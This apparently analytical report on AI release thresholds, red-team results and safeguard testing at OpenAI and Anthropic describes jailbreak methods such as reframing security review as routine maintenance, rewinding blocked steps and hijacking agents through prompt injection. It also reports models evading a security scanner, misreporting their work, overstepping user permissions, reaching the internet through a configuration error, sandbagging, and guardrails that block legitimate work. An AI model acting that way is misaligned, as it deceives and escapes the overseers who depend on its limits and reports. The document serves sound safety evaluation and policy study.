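A developer that does set a numerical limit still has to specify what the number measures. Suppose a red team tries ten attack classes, with 100 attempts in each. Nothing works in nine of the classes, and nine attempts succeed in the tenth. The average success rate is:

(9 × 0% + 1 × 9%) / 10 = 0.9%

The system passes if the developer's limit is an average of 1%, but it fails if the limit is 1% in every class, because its worst class is at 9%.

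A limit on each class is more realistic than a limit on the average when attackers can choose their methods. An attacker who finds the weak class has no reason to use the other nine. In ten independent tries, that attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. The same calculation using the average success rate gives only 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6%.

A developer can also lower the pooled success rate without fixing anything. If the team runs 1,000 attempts in each of the nine strong classes and keeps 100 in the weak one, it records nine successes in 9,100 attempts. The pooled rate is then about 0.1%, although the weak class is as weak as before. This can happen unintentionally, because automated attackers make it easy to repeat the tests that are simplest to run.

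Limits on the worst class have a different problem, which is that a system that meets them can still fail the test by chance. Suppose another system has a true success rate of 0.5% in all ten classes, well within the 1% limit. The team makes 200 attempts in each class, and a class fails if three or more succeed. Any one class will fail about 8% of the time, so at least one of the ten will fail about 56% of the time. With 2,000 attempts in each class, the chance that at least one fails drops below 2%, but the team has to make 20,000 attempts in total.

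A sensible release rule would limit the attack success rate for each class according to the damage a successful attack could do. A 1% rate might be acceptable for an attack that spoils a draft and unacceptable for one that gets help with a weapon. The rule would also require enough attempts to detect a breach of each limit, and state how much time and access the attackers have.

### The cost of blocking legitimate requests

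A useful threshold also has to reflect the legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

Suppose the system with the weak class gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks of that class and nine succeed. A stricter filter would cut the success rate from 9% to 0.5%, but would also block 2% of legitimate requests, or about 20,000 a day. It would stop 8.5 more attacks a day on average, and block about 2,350 legitimate requests for each one.

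The developer could instead apply the stricter filter only to users it has flagged as risky. If these users send 5% of the legitimate requests and 80% of the attacks, the options are:

| Option | Attacks that get through each day | Extra legitimate requests blocked each day | Success rate in the weak class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 0 | 9% |
| Stricter filter for everyone | 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
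| Stricter filter for flagged users | 2.2 | 1,000 | 2.2% |

Filtering only the flagged users blocks about 150 requests for each attack stopped, which is far fewer, but it fails a 1% limit. If the attacks could lead to a biological weapon, the developer should probably accept the 20,000 blocked requests or not release that capability at all. If the attacks produce insulting poems, even 1,000 blocked requests are hard to justify.

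Real developers make similar choices. Anthropic blocks many low-risk cyber requests to Fable 5 as a safety margin, so some defenders lose help that would have been harmless. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that the model can treat users flagged as potentially high risk differently. OpenAI's framework sets no limit on how many legitimate requests can be blocked, but the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

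Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs.

### Decisions between yes and no

In recent decisions, developers have released a model to only some people, switched off some of its functions, kept it for internal use, or stopped training it.

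GPT-5.6 began as a limited preview. The US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release, with each customer approved individually, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The stated reason was security concerns, but it is unclear what test results, if any, the government had seen. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that series, High rather than Critical for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's own framework, that rating allowed a general release with adequate safeguards. The release therefore seems to have been limited because of the government's request rather than OpenAI's threshold.

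Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and generally available Fable 5 are the same model, so the capability decision was the same for both. To limit misuse, Anthropic relies much more on choosing the users for Mythos 5, while for Fable 5 it relies on safeguards that have to withstand attacks from anyone who opens an account.

OpenAI's framework recognises this second approach as "trust-based access", which rests on the claim that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. A red team can test that claim too, but it needs different attacks, such as seeking approval under a false identity, returning after a ban, or taking over an approved user's account. Jailbreaking the model would reveal very little about whether the vetting works.

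The decisions about GPT-6 Astra began during training. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during an internal cyber test, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its models. In August, it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in its next model. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason for more caution, which is sensible because capability tests only give a lower bound on what a model can do.

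Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting its rules and paused its largest planned training run. Smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls after the earlier two-week pause. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements. Later, it initially let only testers use Astra's advanced cyber functions.

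The threshold had an effect, since such a pause is expensive. But OpenAI both wrote the new requirements and decided when it had met them, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the company followed its original rule or replaced it.

Other developers may decide differently. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had different models and different incidents, so either decision could have been right. But both were preparing to go public, which gave them a financial reason to avoid delays.

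Sometimes the decisive evidence comes from use rather than a planned test. OpenAI describes a model that, during internal use, took a series of steps to get around a security scanner. The model's reasoning showed that it was trying to avoid the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved, so a release threshold based only on single actions would have missed the problem. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, built monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions, and made new evaluations from the incidents.

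### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the fullest explanation for the scrapped release in an interview for the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports Jain's account that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at "scope authorization", or staying within what the user has permitted. It would push ahead without asking, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that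 might be unsafe.

These faults may be connected to the model's strengths. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may also get around obstacles meant to stop it.

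The decisive evidence therefore came from internal alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. These problems appeared without anyone jailbreaking the model, so a red team that only played malicious users could have found that the model resisted attacks very well and recommended release.

The decision also doesn't correspond to any published capability level, because deception isn't one of the three kinds of capability in the Preparedness Framework. The closest part of the framework is its list of safeguards against a misaligned model, which includes evidence that the model shows few signs of deception and consistently follows instructions. Zeff's report suggests that OpenAI based the decision at least partly on a comparison with the model's predecessor. That test is practical for a developer, but it depends on how good the predecessor was.

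OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, so the model has no system card showing its scores, the pass mark or the role of outside testers. It is also unclear whether OpenAI considered a restricted release, or whether the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agreed. The case is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercially valuable release. It is much weaker evidence of where the pass mark is, because outsiders can't tell whether the model missed it narrowly or by a long way.

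News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or scrapped it. Zeff wrote that the company would concentrate on making future models safer, and by mid-November it had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI can therefore release a model with a Critical rating if it judges the safeguards good enough, whereas it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment results.

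### Three reviews instead of one

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes release to outside users as the last of three stages, after research and use by employees. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes.

In the research stage, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape. Any contact with the internet alerts the security team and automatically halts the work. Staff can also order a job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

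Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

This arrangement addresses a weakness of relying on a single check before launch. A model that can break into other systems may do damage while it is still in development. OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A release review in late October would have been too late to prevent the model from getting that access.

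In the statement, OpenAI says it can respond to a failure by stopping a model in 35 seconds. It doesn't say how often an attack may succeed, or how often monitors may miss one, before it refuses to move a model to the next stage. OpenAI says its stronger requirements for evidence slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed.

### Are the thresholds too vague?

Critics complain that companies can interpret such thresholds however they like. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company and finds its structure more sensible than before. But it objects that the safeguards sections do not state any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair. If a red team found one universal jailbreak after 200 hours, two people reading its report could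 disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework would not settle the disagreement.

Companies can also change the rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it was still rewriting its rules in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that one had. Anthropic promised to pause but dropped the promise before it publicly had to keep it. Both companies may have had good reasons, but a threshold is a weaker commitment if the company can revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

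OpenAI's framework says it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Public notice is better than a silent change, but a company that only has to be safer than its least careful rival could still end up with weak safeguards.

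People who prefer judgement to fixed thresholds usually argue that fixed numbers become obsolete. A capability test that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones may become too easy, and new tools can make an old model more capable without further training. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by fixing the point of comparison instead of the score. For biological weapons, it asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as AI tools improve. Under its cyber policy for Fable 5, Anthropic compares requests with what other current models can do. This gives a more realistic picture of what an attacker gains, but the standard can change as those models improve.

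Fixed thresholds can also be gamed. A developer that must meet a 1% average could add easy tests until it passed, as in the example of the ten attack classes. A model might also do worse on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach to sandbagging is to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A human reviewer who sees all the evidence is more likely to catch either problem than a rule based on one score.

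This defence is stronger for capability than for safeguards. A capability such as "can carry out a novel cyber attack" is hard to define with a lasting number. But OpenAI's process already calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, so publishing it would not require a new kind of measurement. The company could set the mark before testing and publish it with the result, the red-teamers' time and access, and the share of legitimate requests blocked. If the mark became obsolete, the company could replace it for the next model and explain why. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a developer tolerates, say, a 0.5% success rate, and outsiders could see whether the standard had slipped.

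In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve. A good safety case would have to explain why the tested attack classes are the relevant ones, which a single pass mark doesn't do. But it can still be wrong, and a long document gives developers more room to justify a decision they have already made.

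Shared thresholds would make it harder for one company to change its own threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards at each agreed limit. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, much as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of judging when a model has reached a limit. The first safety check would assess how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or the requirements for passing the check.

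## What did different testers find when they attacked the same model?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after several groups had attacked its cyber safeguards. Some never got past them, but UK AISI found a jailbreak within hours. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

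The classifiers work in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. That model blocks or allows the conversation based on its content and the probe's output. Anthropic trained this system on examples of forbidden cyber conversations, then kept adding attacks from its own automated red teamers to the training data.

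To test the classifiers, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware or a worm, and taking over a target system. It kept the tasks easy enough for two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, to complete most of the time. If a tester couldn't get Fable 5 to finish one, the safeguards were a more likely reason than a lack of ability. Many of the testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself.

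### The tests before release

| Tester | Target | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns; could rewind after a block | Not stated | Completed 5% of the tasks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | Free choice of tests | A few hours, then about two days | Single-turn jailbreak within hours; later, parts of multi-step attacks |
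| Public bounty | Stand-in | Claude Code on the Gray Swan platform; no API, no rewinding | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | As above, for verified participants | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | Own attack software | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
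| 10a Labs | Not specified | One ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Stand-in | Example tasks | Not stated | No task completed; uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | Free choice of tests | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single-turn request answered |

The automated attacker gives the best comparison between models because it tried to get each one to do the same kind of work. The attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 that refuses nothing, and it could split a task into smaller pieces to make it look harmless. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider that 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

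The drop from 57% to 5% is good evidence that the new classifiers made a difference, but it may overstate how well they would stop an unfamiliar attacker. Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on attacks by its own automated red teamers, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize this attacker's methods.

UK AISI used automated attacks, manual jailbreaking and probing by cybersecurity experts. Its first jailbreak got Fable 5 to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, its red team had extended the method to agentic tasks and sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. The team could not yet reliably get the model to complete a long attack, but was working on changes that might make this possible. Anthropic released the model while the testing continued.

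Trajectory Labs, a testing company, came closest to a serious complete attack. It used its own software and many attempts to get the stand-in to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The company had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Its jailbreaks for several simpler tasks did not work on other tasks.

Trajectory Labs also spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique UK AISI developed in February 2026, according to CNAS. The work produced some single-turn answers and limited progress on agentic tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

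The other firms had less success. 10a Labs tried various established jailbreaks on its ransomware task and found that the classifiers detected an attack's overall pattern once enough pieces appeared together, even without obviously risky keywords. ALICE could not complete any task, but it noticed that the classifiers were inconsistent on borderline requests that might come from either an attacker or a defender. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in that area days after the release.

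### Why the results differ

Being able to rewind makes long attacks much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has 12 steps, each with a 70% chance of getting past the safeguards. If one block ends the attempt, the attack succeeds 1.4% of the time (0.7¹² ≈ 0.014). If the attacker can go back after a block and try each step up to three times, the chance of passing each step rises to 97.3%, and the attack succeeds about 72% of the time. The example assumes that the tries are independent, but it shows why a jailbreak that often works on single questions can fail on a long task, and why Anthropic's automated attacker had a big advantage over people in the bounties, who could not rewind.

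Bounty participants had no API access either. An API lets a program send requests directly to the model, so without it they couldn't run highly automated attacks. Their 2,000 failed submissions in the private bounty would put the success rate below about 0.15% if every submission were an independent try of equal quality. But that figure would apply only under the bounty's restrictions. A criminal with an API account would not face them, although Anthropic might notice and ban the account.

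The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty took around 1,000 hours, which is about 36 seconds each. Many were presumably quick variations on the same idea. UK AISI's specialists made more progress in a few days than the public did in those 1,000 hours, though they had a different target and fewer restrictions. The two jailbreaks that won in the public bounty worked only on simpler tasks with more obvious legitimate uses, and each needed wording or software designed for its task.

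Results on the stand-in, Opus 4.8, may not carry over to Fable 5. A probe reads the internal activity of one particular model, so Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8, and an attack that gets past one probe might not get past the other. An attacker would also gain more by breaking Fable 5. In another Firefox test, Anthropic gave the models known crashes and asked them to write working exploits. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without these safeguards, succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A jailbreak for the stand-in would be much more worrying if it also worked on Fable 5.

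The unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with 0% of harmful single-turn requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, with or without a jailbreak. UK AISI got answers to single-turn requests within hours. The two results are compatible because the partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, while UK AISI developed its own. Developers can train classifiers to recognise published attacks, so resisting them is a minimum requirement for a new model.

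In a separate capability test, Anthropic measured how long Fable 5's safeguards took to react. It gave the model up to 300 turns to exploit vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. No one tried to hide the purpose of the work, and the safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. That delay might matter little in an attack that takes hundreds of turns, but a shorter attack could finish before the safeguards reacted.

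UK AISI warned that its timings don't measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models. It had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, which were new to it. Some of the two days probably went into building tools that it could reuse on the next model. Jailbreaking another company's model in one day would therefore not show that Fable 5's safeguards were twice as strong.

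Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's expectation depends on what "hold up" means, which Anthropic did not define. If a single harmful answer counts as a failure, they lasted only hours. No tester had found a universal jailbreak by the release date, but UK AISI had spent less than three days on the final version when it gave its interim results, which is hardly long enough to check whether the safeguards could last several days. Trajectory Labs spent longer, but on the stand-in. The evidence supports the system card's conclusion, that jailbreaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but possible, better than it supports any estimate in days.

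### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within days of the release. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has put in at least $13 billion, told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

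At least five other companies also took their concerns to senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to an Axios report that The Decoder summarises. This suggests that the government had more than one source of concern, but the number of complaints doesn't show how many companies had tested the model themselves.

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened on 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no details of the "national security threat". *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser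 to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from accessing either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the export laws for publicly accessible AI systems.

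Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling every model with such a flaw would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic also listed the US government among the groups that had helped attack the safeguards before launch, so the government's pre-release testing had not prevented a dispute over what counted as an acceptable result.

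### How serious was the jailbreak?

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, describes how Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. It reports that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as routine maintenance. Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had done so.

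Moussouris doesn't think the finding was a jailbreak. Programmers need to be able to ask a model to fix a flaw and test the fix, and finding the flaw is part of that work. On this view, Fable 5 was right to help with the maintenance, and if the safeguards made a mistake, it was refusing the original request.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best evidence that the finding was minor. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and others could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case from Amazon's report, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the severity scale Anthropic published afterwards, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest grade.

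About 100 security professionals agreed and signed an open letter against the controls, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*. They argued that Anthropic's strongest models were good but not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that withdrawing them hurt defenders. Most signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence about what other models could do than about the jailbreak.

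Officials replied that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities. A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Officials also worried that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Kahn partly agrees, because an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in someone else's code, even though Amazon's researchers had not unlocked the model's greatest strength, linking several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without human help.

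The comparison with weaker models shows only that Fable 5 found nothing special in the code that Amazon's researchers gave it. If that code contained only simple flaws, the test could not show whether the same jailbreak would have made Fable 5 reveal difficult ones that weaker models miss. To find out, testers would have had to repeat the comparison on code with much harder flaws. On 12 June, officials could reasonably have wanted that answer before leaving the model available to the public, but they could have asked for a quick test instead of giving Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models.

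The order may not reflect how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was, because they had other reasons to act. One of Albergotti's sources said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Sacks denied that it had.

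The evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, but on 30 June the company made the broader claim that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were "minor". It meant that they got the model to answer requests that Anthropic blocks only as a safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. UK AISI, however, had got answers about exploiting vulnerabilities, and its later method sometimes enabled several malicious steps in a row. These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim, unless the company was counting only reports made after the release.

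An uninvited researcher known as Pliny also posted an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The article distinguishes getting past a model's refusal in conversation from defeating a separate classifier. Judging such a claim requires knowing which safeguard failed as well as what the model produced.

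### The new classifier

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the report more than 99% of the time. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier stops variants.

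The fix also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it did not say how many, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was worth the added false alarms. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it had little security benefit.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Her first prediction was wrong if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix, but Anthropic's own account supports the second. In July, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while attackers carry on.

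US CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no success rates and doesn't describe the attacks. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued its order. Their view can be consistent with the order, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness that officials want fixed.

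On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, under what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a "fragile truce". Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could attack both before a broad release.

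### Later tests of Fable 5

Nicola Franco at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a larger outside test, reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Franco used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests, most of them unrelated to hacking. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, rated the answer harmful.

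Testers ran two kinds of attack in full against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. One tried many versions of a prompt, using the model's replies to guide the search. The other rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive.

| Model | Success rate, all subjects | Success rate, cybersecurity | Attempts that got any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 9.24% | 91.0% |
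| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.28% | 56.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 1.17% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 resisted the attacks best overall, and their success rate against it on cybersecurity requests was close to zero. On requests to develop exploits, the attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against Fable 5. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the new safeguards were much stronger than the old ones, although the testers used different requests, attacks and judges from Anthropic's.

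The result is compatible with UK AISI's jailbreak. Franco's attacker was a language model that worked without a human expert and searched only three rounds deep. Franco also tested whether the models would answer harmful requests, whereas Anthropic's tasks required them to carry out attacks with tools. A near-zero success rate in this test is therefore weak evidence of how Fable 5 would resist a skilled team with several days to spend on one target.

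Fable 5's overall lead comes partly from how often it gave no answer. Among the requests each model did answer, the searching attack succeeded at nearly the same rate against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%), while the persuasive attack still succeeded much less often against Fable 5 (0.7% versus 3.1%). Franco concludes that Fable 5 resists persuasion better but owes much of its advantage against the searching attack to declining more often. Blocking a harmful request is a success for safety however it happens, but Franco sent only harmful requests, so the study can't show how many legitimate ones Fable 5 would also have blocked.

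A good result on hacking doesn't imply a good result elsewhere. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, where attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and it did worse than both other models. The cyber classifiers were not designed to stop misinformation, and the groups that tested them before the release had no reason to look for it.

In its own apps, Anthropic passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which is less protected than Fable 5. The low success rates of attacks on Fable 5 therefore measure how well Anthropic protects the abilities that only the stronger Fable 5 has, not how hard it is for an attacker to get help from any Claude model.

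Fable 5.1 came out in September. In Franco's test, it was easier to break overall than Fable 5, and the persuasive attack succeeded 7.6% of the time, up from 0.4% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which might account for some of the difference, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Fable 5.1 did better, however, on requests involving harm to children, where the searching attack's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

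Anthropic changed the rules for Fable 5.1 as well. According to its *System Card* (2026), any user may ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The model's classifiers also raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. By September, Fable 5.1 was therefore allowed to do much of what had led the government to restrict Fable 5 in June. A tester who repeated Amazon's experiment on Fable 5.1 would have to record most of the result as permitted use, and would have a finding only if the model went on to write an exploit.

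## What have outside testers found in other systems?

Most of the published outside tests of other systems concern OpenAI's models. In several, government specialists broke safeguards that OpenAI had already tested heavily. Much of the detail comes from OpenAI's own publications, so the company decided what to include.

### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can act for a user on websites, including ones where the user has logged in. Early access helped US CAISI's specialists understand how it worked, and they later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found.

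The specialists found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which a prompt injection takes control of an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

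CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI calls the flaws novel, so its own tests had presumably missed them. The company doesn't say how long CAISI worked on the attack, or whether CAISI tested the fix.

CAISI's team included experts in both computer security and AI agents, which probably helped it recognize that the two software flaws were dangerous. A security tester who found only those flaws might have recorded them as harmless. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to look for the flaws.

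### UK AISI's attacks on OpenAI's safeguards

UK AISI has attacked OpenAI's safeguards over several generations of models. The testing began in May 2025 with the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that UK AISI could test others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers.

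UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, and configuration mistakes that let someone send or receive harmful material without triggering any moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement, and its classifier training. UK AISI then attacked again. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

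OpenAI says UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger after this work. OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Its other stress tests of the biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, but UK AISI found the configuration mistakes when it tested the product end to end.

GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red teaming for advanced cyber and biological capabilities, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. UK AISI's red team developed a universal jailbreak for cyber attacks in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks.

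OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder, UK AISI could not check how well the final version worked because the version it had was misconfigured. The public record therefore contains no outside evidence of whether the updates fixed the serious flaw that the original jailbreak exposed.

### What 700,000 GPU-hours missed

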